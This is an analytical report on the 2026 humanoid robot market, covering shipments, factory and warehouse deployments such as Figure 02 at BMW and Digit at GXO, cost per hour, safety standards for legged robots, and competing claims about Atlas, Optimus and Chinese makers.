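#### AgiBot

AgiBot is growing faster than Unitree, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly double its revenue for all of 2025. It aims for more than 10 billion yuan in revenue in 2027, which would require two and a half times its current rate of sales. AgiBot is still privately owned, and its half-year figure comes from co-founder Peng Zhihui. The article does not include a profit or loss figure.

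Analysts' estimates of AgiBot's shipments from the start of 2025 to September 2026 add up to about 19,500, close to the 20,000 robots the company says it has built in total. That suggests it hasn't accumulated a large stock of unsold robots, although the estimates are based partly on AgiBot's own reports.

AgiBot's share of shipments fell from 43 percent in the first half of 2026 to 28.8 percent in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Its sales held roughly steady at 4,600 for the quarter, against an average of 4,850 in the previous two. UBTech supplied much of the market's growth, with about 3,200 robots in the third quarter, up from roughly 1,000 in the previous six months. Its new U1 series, for reception and guidance, may explain part of that jump.

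### Is there enough demand?

Shipments have continued to grow. Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026 now looks cautious, because makers would need to ship only 12,000 in the last quarter to reach it. IDC has also raised its forecast for 2030. In April, its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 shipments that year, and by September the firm was predicting more than 750,000.

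But many companies can build more robots than they can sell. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, had about 1,000 orders in June and said it could deliver 5,000 robots during the year. Chibo Tang of the investment firm Gobi Partners told Chan that humanoids still had too few uses for makers to reach real mass production. Frost & Sullivan found that the research and education market had shrunk slightly and that entertainment, the largest market, was roughly flat. Growth will have to come from shops, public places and factories, where customers are more likely to expect a robot's work to justify its price.

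Investors have become more cautious. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that investment in the sector fell 75 percent, from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October. One or two large deals can swing monthly figures, but stock market listings have slowed too. In August, 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong. By early December, no other humanoid maker had followed Unitree onto the market. Leju had suspended its plans, Fine Motion had withdrawn its application and AgiBot had reportedly delayed its listing.

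The research firm GGII expects at least 15 percent of Chinese humanoid companies to fail or be acquired within three years, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. That would be a small share for an industry with so many similar products, and the largest companies could become stronger if they took over the others' engineers and customers.

Trade rules are another obstacle. The United States now generally refuses to give new foreign-made advanced robots the radio approval they need to be imported or sold, although models approved earlier can stay on sale. From 29 December 2026, China will also require export licences for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software. The licences could slow down both Chinese companies that sell abroad and foreign makers that buy Chinese joints. Customers outside China bought only 15 to 22 percent of humanoids in the first half of the year, so these rules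 threaten Chinese makers' expansion more than their present lead.

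## How much useful work can humanoids do today?

Humanoids can move boxes, baskets and sheet-metal parts over short, familiar routes for a whole shift, usually behind a barrier. No company has published enough figures to show that a humanoid does this work as cheaply as a person. GXO, a logistics company that has run more than 45 humanoid pilots, has not yet seen the full return on its investment (Koetsier, 2026, *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids*).

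Few of the humanoids shipped so far have jobs like these. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an October estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot. He thought about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. A McKinsey consultant's earlier estimate, for factories alone, was about 200.

### How do you measure a robot's work?

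Four measures matter most to the manager of a factory or warehouse:

- **Pace** is the robot's hourly output as a share of a person's on the same job.
- **Hours between failures** is the robot's running time divided by its number of breakdowns.
- **Interventions** are the times a person has to free, correct or restart the robot.
- **Cost per task** is everything the owner spends on the robot, including upkeep and supervision, divided by the number of tasks it completes correctly.

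A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. If a robot works at 80 percent of human pace but gets stuck once an hour and waits ten minutes for help, its real pace is 67 percent, and someone has to stay nearby to help it. Makers prefer to publish totals, such as 100,000 boxes moved. A large fleet could reach that total in a week and a single robot in two years, so readers can infer little from it about any of the four measures.

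### Figure's sheet-metal job at BMW

The fullest record of a humanoid working in a car plant comes from BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the Figure 02 robot loaded sheet metal in 2025. In each cycle it took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour weekday shifts, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the carmaker's own account, also reports that the robot helped build more than 30,000 cars.

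The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, so the work probably needed only one robot at a time. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a Figure robot practised only in off-hours until March 2025, although Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, had boasted of a "fleet" in February. It then started working during production hours, still as a single robot with one limited chore.

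Figure published three targets for the job but did not publish the results. The robot had to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, place all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles, and finish every shift without a person pausing or resetting it.

Figure 02 loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time. At three parts per cycle, that is an average of about 150 seconds per cycle. At its target of 84 seconds, it would have loaded about 160,000 parts in the same time, so its output was 56 percent of what the target allowed. The running time may include hours when the line had stopped or the fixture was full, so the robot could have met its target whenever there was work to do.

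The accuracy target is also less strict than it looks. A ten-hour shift fits 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that got 99 percent right would still load about four sets of parts wrongly. To meet the third target, zero interventions, it would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself.

Figure says hardware failures were minimal but gives no number. The forearm failed most often because it packs three degrees of freedom, wiring and heat into a small space. Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of its next robot, Figure 03, and retired Figure 02.

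Figure 03 has since gone to Spartanburg for a different job, parts sequencing, which is also what Hyundai wants Atlas to do. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the robot sorting thin-walled parts into slots and pulling a heavy cart. This is harder than loading a fixture because the parts arrive in different positions and the robot has to step and reach at the same time. The company calls it a first demonstration and gives no speed or error rate.

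### Digit in warehouses and factories

Agility Robotics has the longest record of commercial work. Its robot Digit began a pilot at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, in late 2023, and the companies signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit moves plastic boxes, called totes, from wheeled robots to a conveyor. It also stacks totes on the floor.

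Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes in a commercial deployment (*Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*, 2025). If the count started with the June 2024 agreement, the whole site averaged fewer than 300 totes per working day. One robot moving a tote every minute could do that in five hours. The low average could mean that Digit worked slowly, worked short hours, or had little to do.

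Nearly a year later, EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) still gave the total as "more than 100,000". Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's slides from October list three robots at GXO and an accuracy of about 98 percent "while on-task", wording that excludes any time the robot spent stopped. At one tote a minute, that accuracy would mean a mistake about every 50 minutes.

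GXO was satisfied enough with Digit to order more. *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* (Peachey, 2026) describes the plan to use the robot at further sites in North Carolina and Tennessee. A repeat order from a customer that has seen the unpublished figures is better evidence that Digit is useful than the number of totes it has moved, though GXO may be paying partly to learn.

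Digit's other well-described job is at the German parts maker Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina. The robot carries 25-pound baskets of metal parts from a stamping press to a conveyor. Each trip takes about a minute, and it works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. At that rate, it could move at most 480 baskets a day, or about 5.4 tonnes. The person who used to do this job became a supervisor when the robot took over.

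The number of robots is uncertain even here. Schaeffler said in December 2025 and again in July 2026 that it had three Digits in its American plants, while Agility's slides give eight. Neither company has published how fast Digit works compared with a person or how long it runs between failures. Futurism's *Call The Sitter* reports that an Agility contractor watched the robot throughout its eight-hour day.

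### What does an hour of Digit's work cost?

Agility had to publish its prices when it was preparing for its November 2026 stock market listing. The new Digit 5 rents for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for setup (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits.

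Spread over a five-year life, the set-up fee brings the total to $107,000 a year. The rent is the same however much the robot works, so the hourly cost depends on the number of shifts. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports the hourly costs in the first and last rows below. The other figures follow from the same prices:

| Robot's working week | Cost per robot hour | Pace needed to match the worker's cost |
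|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (one shift) | $51 | 169% |
| 80 hours (two 8-hour shifts, 5 days) | $26 | 84% |
| 120 hours (two 10-hour shifts, 6 days) | $17 | 56% |

Digit can therefore be slower than a person and still save money, but only in a warehouse that runs long hours. On a single shift, it would have to be much faster than a person to save money. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, notes that a customer pays the full rent even in a quiet month such as February, when the site may drop to one shift.

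The cost per tote depends on how many totes Digit moves in an hour, which Agility has not released. At 60 an hour, a tote would cost 29 cents on the longest week and 86 cents on the shortest. At 30 an hour, both costs would double. Supervision would add to these costs, and if every robot needed its own full-time watcher, as at Schaeffler, the customer would be paying for both a robot and a worker to get one worker's job done.

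The $2 an hour in Rojas's title comes from the consultancy Roland Berger. It covers running costs such as energy and maintenance in a future with many more robots, but excludes the price of buying or renting one.

Agility's accounts also suggest that customers have bought little of this work so far. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots. That is enough to rent three or four robots for six months at $8,500 a month. The company counts nine customer sites and more than 65,000 operating hours since it began. Revenue understates how much work Digit does, because some customers own their robots and others may have cheaper trial terms, but it does show that very few customers were paying the full rent.

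Agility's order book is far larger, at more than $300 million, but it consists of a single contract for 1,000 robots over three years. The customer has other ties to Agility and can make the order conditional on the robot meeting agreed specifications. Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by November.

### UBTech, Apptronik and the trials of 2026

The Chinese company UBTech sells more robots for factory work than Figure or Agility, mostly to car and electronics plants. UBTech estimated in January that its latest model works at most half as efficiently as a person.

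A robot that works at half a person's pace could still be worthwhile if it were cheap. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids was about $95,000 per robot in the first half of 2026. If one worked 4,000 hours a year for five years at half pace, it would replace 10,000 hours of human work at a cost of $9.50 an hour, before maintenance and supervision. That might appeal to a factory in Germany, but most Chinese factory workers cost less.

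Apptronik reports a much faster robot, Apollo, which reached 96 percent of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as kitting (collecting the parts for a job into one set), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Accounts of a kitting trial at Mercedes-Benz give 96 percent as Apollo's success rate. Both figures may describe the same result, and a success rate doesn't measure speed, since a robot can succeed 96 percent of the time while working at half a person's speed.

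GXO signed a letter of intent in November for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, starting in late 2027. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) notes that the rollout depends on successful trials. Apollo must first meet productivity and safety targets that GXO and Apptronik set jointly, so GXO will have performance data that outsiders lack before it commits to all 1,000 robots.

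Two Chinese trials in 2026 produced more precise results, which Nexithon Technologies reports:

- The G2 from PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, handling a seat-belt component. The time per part fell from 18 seconds to 12.9.
- Sewing robots from Aitu separated pieces of fabric with 97 percent success. The estimated payback time was 18 months.

The G2's result is impressive, and the numbers are consistent, since 2,283 tasks in eight hours is one every 12.6 seconds. The robot was about 40 percent faster than a person if the 18 seconds was a person's time, but if it was the robot's own earlier time, the trial doesn't show how it compares with a person. Eight hours is also too short to measure how often the robot breaks down. The error rate is uncertain too, because a robot that made one mistake in every 1,000 tasks would still have about a 10 percent chance of completing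 2,283 without any.

Aitu's success rate is lower, but its task is harder because fabric bends and sticks together. One failure in 33 attempts may be acceptable if the robot can try again.

### The sceptics' case at CES

Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told a CES panel that his company had been doing "YouTube-video parkour" ten years earlier, but "the hard stuff is useful work" (Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026)). Customers broadly agree. In August, robots at a Beijing competition ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, but GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said in Brady's *GXO CEO* (2026) that he wanted robots strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick.

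The deployments support CCS Insight's view, quoted by TelecomTV, that general-purpose humanoids need much better AI models. Figure 02 and Digit handled only a few kinds of rigid objects, and Agility's engineers mapped each site and set the pickup and drop-off points in advance. These robots became useful because engineers limited what they had to do. Models have improved a lot since January, but the long deployments began before the newest models came out.

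CCS Insight's argument is about general-purpose robots, so it doesn't rule out a profitable robot that only moves totes. But a robot with one job may not need a human shape. Alex Panas, a partner at McKinsey, told WBUR that the right form depends on the use: "In some cases, it may look more humanoid. In some cases, it may not."

At BMW, Figure 02 took about 1.2 million steps over 30,000 cycles, or 40 steps and roughly 11 metres for each set of parts. The robot had to move, which rules out a single arm bolted to the floor, but a pair of arms on wheels could probably have covered the same flat ground. Figure argues that a fixed arm cannot do the new sequencing job either, because somebody has to pull the cart, but that too is an argument for mobility more than for legs.

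GXO is testing robots of both kinds. Digit is a compromise, with birdlike legs and grippers in place of hands. Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person" (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*).

Samm Sacks of the New America think tank told Chan in June that humanoids were expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured environments. The forearm failures at BMW and the careful preparation of Digit's sites fit her description.

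### Do robots improve with data and numbers?

Makers reply that today's results are only a starting point. When Figure 02 was placing up to 1,000 parts a day in 2024, Adcock said the number would "only improve" with more robots, more data and better AI models (BimmerLife (2024)). A trained skill is also software, so a company can copy it from one robot to a thousand, whereas each human trainee has to start from the beginning.

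The published numbers from BMW don't show the improvement Adcock predicted. In 2025 Figure 02 averaged about 720 parts per ten-hour shift, fewer than on its best days the year before. This doesn't prove that the robot got worse, because it compares an average with a peak and output also depends on the pace of the production line. Figure could show whether the robot improved by publishing its cycle time and interventions for its first and last months.

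The clearest improvements have been mechanical. Figure redesigned its robot's wrist, and Agility redesigned Digit's legs for repetitive lifting, which raised the load from about 35 pounds to 50 in the new Digit 5. Both improvements came from working with customers, but they require a new robot rather than a software update.

A skill can in principle be copied to a whole fleet, but each site still needs some setup. Two robots of the same model differ slightly in their joints and cameras, and Figure had to build calibration tools to get consistent results from them. A new warehouse also has its own shelves, conveyors and software. NVIDIA's *Scaling Humanoid Robot Intelligence for Enterprise Applications* presents Digit's work as proof that skills learned in simulation carry "straight into" warehouses. That may well be true, but somebody still has to map the building and connect the robot to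 the warehouse's systems.

GXO had three Digit robots at its site after nearly three years, which suggests that copying a working robot is not the only obstacle to expansion. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, gave Bloomberg a reason unrelated to AI, reported in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). He said a warehouse cannot take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. He gave the size as 10 by 20, presumably in feet, so 150 enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet.

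### Why can't a humanoid simply switch off?

An ordinary robot arm has brakes in its joints. When someone presses the emergency stop, the power goes off, the brakes lock and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints and moving its feet, so it collapses without power. Brakes wouldn't solve this, because a robot that froze mid-step would topple over.

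A falling humanoid can do serious harm. Digit is 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 65 kg. If a rigid pole of that height tipped over, its top would hit the floor at about 26 km/h. A robot can bend its knees or put out an arm to soften the fall, but only while it has power and its software is working.

Digit 5 detects people nearby and stops or sits down, using lights and sounds to warn them before it moves. Sitting brings its weight close to the floor, so it has less far to fall, but sitting down takes time. If the robot needed two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second would cover 3.2 metres. The robot would also need to allow for its height, in case it fell towards them, so it should react when the person is about five metres away.

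People in a warehouse often pass much closer than that. A robot that sat down every time would be safe but get little done, so working without a barrier may slow it down. Atlas has the same problem because it pauses when people come near. A wheeled robot with a wide, heavy base can stop and cut its power without falling, which is a strong reason to prefer wheels wherever the floor is flat.

Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal, although NVIDIA describes GXO's robots as working "alongside human crews". The two new GXO sites will start with the older Digit 4 in early 2027 and move to Digit 5 later, so they will probably need barriers at first. Agility plans to release Digit 5 to selected customers in the first half of 2027 and more widely by the end of that year.

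#### The missing safety standard

No finished international standard covers these machines. According to the proposal for one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the existing standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites.

By June 2026, the new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee draft stage, in which national experts comment on the text. It still had to pass a wider vote before publication. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. DIN's *Robotics* lists a project, begun in March 2026,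 to adopt the standard in Europe.

The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it won't cover homes or shops. It also excludes robots whose movement is entirely remote-controlled, and freezers, where Kelleher says GXO is working with humanoids.

This first part covers only the robot. ISO plans a second part on how to install robots safely for a particular job. Both matter because a robot that is safe carrying an empty plastic tote may be dangerous carrying a basket of sharp metal parts. Until the standards are ready, makers and customers have to assess the risks themselves, and a barrier is the easiest precaution to justify.

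## How have observers ranked Atlas against Optimus and the Chinese robots?

Several reviewers at CES preferred Atlas, the research firm Omdia gave its best marks to AgiBot, and Elon Musk puts Tesla first. They disagree partly because reviewers at a trade show see how a robot moves, while market analysts also look at how many the company can make and sell. There seems to be no published test in which Atlas, Optimus and a leading Chinese robot did the same tasks, so all these rankings rest on indirect evidence.

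### Why did Atlas win an award at CES?

More than 40 voters from CNET, PCMag, Mashable, ZDNET and Lifehacker, all part of CNET Group, chose Atlas as the best robot of the show. They called it "hands-down the best of the humanoid bunch", as quoted in Hyundai Motor Group's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Named 'Best Robot' in Best of CES™ 2026 Awards* (2026). The voters had an advantage over people who rank robots from videos because they could see dozens of machines within a few days and companies could not edit out falls.

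The panel based its award on two machines, praising the prototype's natural walk and the product version's sleek design. But an engineer was steering the prototype, and the product version on display didn't move.

The panel also said the product version was ready to go into Hyundai's factories "from this year", but according to the same press release, Atlas is due to start work at Hyundai's plant in Georgia in 2028. The panel may have been thinking of the robots Hyundai expected to receive during 2026, but those were for training.

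Atlas did not win against a field of humanoids either. Byun (2026), in *Hyundai's Atlas humanoid wins best robot award at CES 2026*, names two of the other finalists, Jackery's Solar Mars Bot and Beatbot's RoboTurtle, and neither is a humanoid. The result doesn't show how close any rival humanoid came, and Tesla had no official stand where voters could have judged Optimus.

Other publications picked other winners. Engadget (2026) chose SwitchBot's H1, the wheeled home robot, because SwitchBot planned to sell it that year, a commitment few other exhibitors would make. The technology site Ubergizmo gave AgiBot an award for its range of robots and its simulation software, according to an AgiBot press release, AAP's *AGIBOT's Humanoid Robots Take Home Multiple Best of CES 2026 Awards*. Both choices are reasonable. A household cannot buy an Atlas, and a theme park that needs robots for several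 jobs may care more about AgiBot's range than about how naturally one model walks.

### What did TechRadar's reviewer see?

The most detailed first-hand comparison is TechRadar's *CES 2026 robots were wild, silly, and sometimes disappointing*, in which Lance Ulanoff wrote that most of the robots "paled in comparison" to Atlas. More than ten years earlier, he had seen an early Atlas at a DARPA competition where the robots struggled to open a door. At CES he watched the new Atlas get up from an awkward position on the floor, walk, wave and dance.

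Ulanoff also reported how other robots failed:

- SwitchBot's H1 left part of a garment hanging out of a washing machine, tried to shut the door on it and did not notice that the door had stayed open.
- Fourier's robot won at noughts and crosses but could not place its foam pieces squarely, so he sometimes reached in to straighten them.
- EngineAI's small boxing robots never landed a punch.

These failures are useful evidence about those robots, but they do not show that Atlas would have done better. Hyundai chose what Atlas would do on stage, and the demonstration did not include loading a washing machine or playing a game with a stranger. Companies that let visitors interact with their robots give them many chances to see the robots fail.

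Ulanoff judged that Atlas had a better sense of its surroundings than most robots at the show. The stage performance isn't evidence of that, because the robot's pilot could see the stage. The parts-sorting demonstration at Hyundai's booth is better evidence, because trained software controlled the robot there and had to find each part, though engineers stood by to take over.

He hedged his overall verdict, writing that Atlas "may, in fact, be the best of them". He noted that Figure 03 and 1X's NEO were not at the show and that Optimus appeared only briefly. His article supports only the narrower claim that Atlas was among the most impressive humanoids on show in Las Vegas that week.

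### Electrek's case for Atlas

Fred Lambert, editor of the electric vehicle news site Electrek, went further than the CES reviewers. In *Elon Musk wishes NVIDIA luck on self-driving* (2026), he wrote that Atlas was "emerging as the leader in humanoid robots". He argued that no rival had the same combination of Hyundai's manufacturing experience, Boston Dynamics' three decades in robotics and Google's AI. He found no evidence that Tesla had any lead.

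Lambert gives good reasons to expect Atlas to do well. A humanoid maker needs people to build the robot cheaply, make it move and train its AI, and Boston Dynamics had a capable partner for each job it could not do alone. But these reasons concern the company's resources, and its partnership with Google DeepMind was brand new in January.

Lambert also wrongly claimed that Atlas was "already doing useful work" in Hyundai's Georgia plant, contrasting it with an Optimus that fell over while handing out water bottles under teleoperation. Atlas had only completed a trial there, in an area separate from the production line, and Hyundai did not plan to give it a production job until 2028. Electrek wrote in the spring that Boston Dynamics was shipping Atlas to Hyundai factories, but Hyundai's training centre did not begin pilot operations until June, and the robots there were still learning in the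 autumn.

The mistake made two unfinished robots look like a failure and a working product. The January evidence showed only that Atlas had given a better public demonstration than Optimus and had practised a real factory task.

#### An uneven comparison of specifications

Electrek's table of specifications also favours Atlas. It compares the new Atlas with Optimus Gen 2, an older version with 11 degrees of freedom in each hand, although in 2024 Tesla had shown a hand with 22.

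Electrek lists payloads of 50 kg for Atlas and 20 kg for Optimus, but the two figures may not be comparable. Atlas can lift 50 kg only for a moment, and its limit for sustained work is 30 kg. Electrek does not say how long Optimus can hold 20 kg. If that is a sustained figure, Atlas can lift one and a half times as much as Optimus in sustained work, rather than two and a half times.

Atlas is also much heavier. Dividing payload by body weight gives:

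| Robot | Payload | Body weight | Payload as a share of body weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, for a moment | 50 kg | 90 kg | 56% |
| Atlas, sustained | 30 kg | 90 kg | 33% |
| Optimus Gen 2, duration not stated | 20 kg | 57 kg | 35% |

A factory that needs to move a 25 kg wheel should still prefer Atlas, because Optimus Gen 2 could not lift it. The extra strength helps little with light parts, and a lighter robot would do less harm if it fell on someone.

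### Is Musk right that nobody is close to Tesla?

Musk has put Tesla first several times. On a call in April 2025, he told investors that he did not think any company in any country could match it in humanoid robots. Lim (2025) reported in *Elon Musk worries Chinese companies will fill out the world’s top 10* that Musk was "a little concerned" that Chinese companies would fill ranks two to ten. He gave no reasons, and the call ended after that remark.

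Musk had made a similar prediction about cars in November 2023, when he said that the ten leading carmakers of the future would be Tesla and nine Chinese companies. He may be right about both industries, but the repetition suggests that his robot prediction reflects a general view of Tesla and China more than a study of particular robots.

His later claims were about the robot itself. In March 2026 he called Optimus "by far the most advanced robot in the world", according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026). In October he claimed nobody was close to Tesla, Lambert reported.

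The best argument for Musk's view is that a useful general-purpose humanoid will need capable hands, good AI and mass production, and that Tesla is working on all three itself. A company could make progress on all three and still have little to show the public. If Tesla solved its remaining problems, it could probably increase production faster than Boston Dynamics.

But that is a forecast, and Musk's own remarks undermine the claim that Optimus already performs best. On an earnings call transcribed by AllMind, he said that the impressive demonstrations people see online are pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He also said that no humanoid, which would include Optimus, can yet do "generalized tasks", though he predicted that Optimus "will be the first".

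#### A robot that few outsiders can judge

Tesla has made Musk's claim hard to check. Musk told investors in spring 2026 that the company was hesitant to show the new Optimus because competitors would "analyze it frame by frame and copy everything we do", according to eWeek's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale*.

The worry is partly reasonable, because an engineer can learn from a video how far a joint bends, where the motors are and how the robot shifts its weight. A video reveals much less about how to make a small gear that lasts for years, which is one of the problems Tesla is struggling with. Boston Dynamics and Unitree also have designs worth copying, yet they demonstrate their robots in front of crowds.

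BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) includes a photograph of Tesla's Optimus robots on display at a trade fair in Shanghai in November. A display helps people judge a robot's design, but they would need to see it handle unfamiliar objects to judge whether it is the most advanced in the world.

Musk and his rivals are all ranking their own products. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, called Atlas "the world's most capable humanoid" when he accepted the CNET award. Zachary Jackowski, who runs the Atlas programme, promised "the best reliability and economies of scale in the industry" in the company's product announcement. Boston Dynamics didn't support either claim with a comparison, and both deserve the same caution as Musk's.

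#### Are Tesla's only rivals in China?

Musk made a narrower, more defensible claim at Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026. According to 易, he said that every company he knew of that could compete with Tesla in mass-producing humanoids was Chinese. He did not rule out a breakthrough elsewhere.

On current output, he is largely right. Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids, while Hyundai's large robot factory is still a plan. Figure, an American company, may be an exception. Mizuho Bank (2026) reports that Figure opened an automated line in 2025 that can make 12,000 robots a year, and that it wants to reach 100,000 a year within four years. But one estimate put Figure's actual shipments for 2025 at no more than 500.

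Musk also said producing Optimus at scale was at least ten times as hard as designing a prototype, and perhaps a hundred times as hard for some parts. If so, customers should give much more weight to reliable production than to a good demonstration. Tesla has not yet delivered a robot to an outside customer, so it has not earned first place by that standard.

His worry about ranks two to ten has proved well founded, as Chinese companies took the first six places in Omdia's estimate of 2025 shipments.

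The contest is also less clearly between countries than Musk's ranking implies, because Tesla could finish ahead of every Chinese robot maker and still depend on Chinese suppliers. Tesla inspected the factories of several Chinese parts makers in September, and some already have orders for Optimus components, according to 胡. Tuopu is responsible for actuators and parts of the hand, and Sanhua is developing joints. Both plan to supply Tesla from factories in Mexico. Musk said in October that Chinese rules on rare earths, the metals used in strong motor magnets, had set Optimus back by two or three months the year before.

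### Where does Omdia place Boston Dynamics?

Omdia's assessment supports the Chinese companies more strongly than shipment figures do, because it also covers what the robots can do. Shipment figures count every robot equally. A laboratory with $130,000 could buy one Atlas or nine of Unitree's basic G1s, and the G1s would count nine times as much.

The firm rated leading developers in eight categories, which Werner, in *Omdia*, lists:

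- mobility
- payload
- manipulation
- perception and navigation
- AI learning
- customisation
- ability to scale up production and deployment
- commercial impact

AgiBot received the top rating, "Advanced Capability", in six of them, more than any other company. Werner's summary does not identify the six or explain how Omdia tested each ability. The missing testing details matter most for manipulation and AI learning, where a company's demonstration can look much better than its robot's everyday performance.

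The ratings are also for companies, which helps a maker with several products more than Boston Dynamics, which has only one humanoid. AgiBot's small robot may move best and its wheeled one may do the most useful work, but a customer can't buy both strengths in one machine.

Werner names AgiBot, Unitree and Tesla as members of Omdia's first tier and doesn't mention Boston Dynamics. This doesn't establish that Omdia put Atlas in a lower tier, although some have understandably drawn that conclusion. AgiBot's announcement refers to "companies such as Unitree and Tesla", so the three names may be only examples. AgiBot also had little reason to advertise a competitor's rating.

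If Omdia did rank Boston Dynamics lower, the most likely reason would be the two commercial categories. The assessment covered 2025, when Atlas was not on sale and Boston Dynamics had no factory to mass-produce it. Atlas should have scored well on mobility and payload. Even with poor marks in both commercial categories, Boston Dynamics could have matched AgiBot's six top ratings by earning top ratings in all the others.

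However, sales can't be the whole explanation. Tesla had no outside customers in 2025 either, and Omdia still put it in the first tier. Omdia must have given Tesla credit for something else, perhaps its AI or its production plans. Boston Dynamics could make a similar case now that it has Google's models and Hyundai's factory plan, but it announced the Google partnership and the product version of Atlas only in January 2026, so a new assessment might place it differently.

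### Did later verdicts change the picture?

By October, Lambert, who had earlier called Atlas the emerging leader, wrote only that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng "look at least as far along" as Tesla. All three were still working on the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

The companies share a problem, but they may not have made equal progress on it. XPeng's robot hands wore out so quickly in its own factory that they were probably no more durable than Tesla's. Boston Dynamics has shown Atlas sorting parts in public and has agreed to a trial with an outside chipmaker. Tesla has produced far more robots than Boston Dynamics is known to have built. Lambert's verdict is a fair answer to Musk's claim that nobody is close, but it doesn't establish how the three companies rank.

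The Chinese technology press has been harsher about Tesla. The headline of the October article by 胡 called Optimus far less capable than Chinese robots. The article itself supports a more modest view, that no company has fully solved the problems of hands, supply chains and AI. It also quotes Huang Hongsheng, founder of the electronics company Skyworth, who has said repeatedly that none of the hundreds of robot companies makes a profit, although Unitree's published accounts show one.

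Mizuho Bank takes a similar view of the whole field, placing robots with embodied AI, in general, at an early stage of level 2 on a scale of capability levels. Such a scale can be more informative than a ranking because the top-ranked robot may still be unable to do the job.

#### What do bank forecasts tell us?

Bank analysts have mostly estimated the size of the future market. Barclays expects the humanoid market to be worth $200 billion by 2035, and Morgan Stanley expects $5 trillion by 2050. RBC Capital Markets projects $9 trillion by 2050, with China accounting for more than 60 percent, according to Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*.

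People sometimes cite these forecasts in support of one company, but they don't predict which company will win. China could be the largest market while foreign companies supply part of it, just as Tesla sells cars there.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Omdia expects companies to ship 2.6 million humanoids in 2035. If Barclays' $200 billion came entirely from selling those robots, each would cost about $77,000, more than twice the recent average price. Barclays may be counting services and software as well, or expecting more robots. Neither forecast gives investors evidence about the quality of today's machines.

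#### Should humanoids be in the ranking at all?

Some engineers reject the race because they don't think factory robots should be modelled on the human body. RJ Scaringe runs the electric-car maker Rivian and chairs Mind Robotics, which he started to build factory robots. He told CNN that people evolved their shape for many reasons, "none of which have anything to do with manufacturing", BNN Bloomberg reports. Other critics compare building humanoids to designing a car as a mechanical horse.

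Scaringe has a competing product to promote, but none of the rankings discussed so far address his objection that the best humanoid for a job could still be worse than a pair of arms on wheels. The horse comparison is less convincing, because carmakers could rely on roads that already suited wheels, while a robot may have to climb stairs. His objection is still hard to dismiss for robots that work on flat factory floors.

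### Has anyone tested the robots on the same tasks?

The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge compared robots on the same eight tasks, and KAIST's robot beat the best Atlas. Few people would have predicted that from videos of the robots walking, because KAIST's robot could roll on its knees instead.

There seems to be no equivalent for the current machines. Robots raced over 100 metres in Beijing in August 2026, but running speed is a poor guide to how well a robot handles parts in a factory. Benchmarks such as RoboLab-120 compare AI models, so they don't measure differences in motors, hands and batteries.

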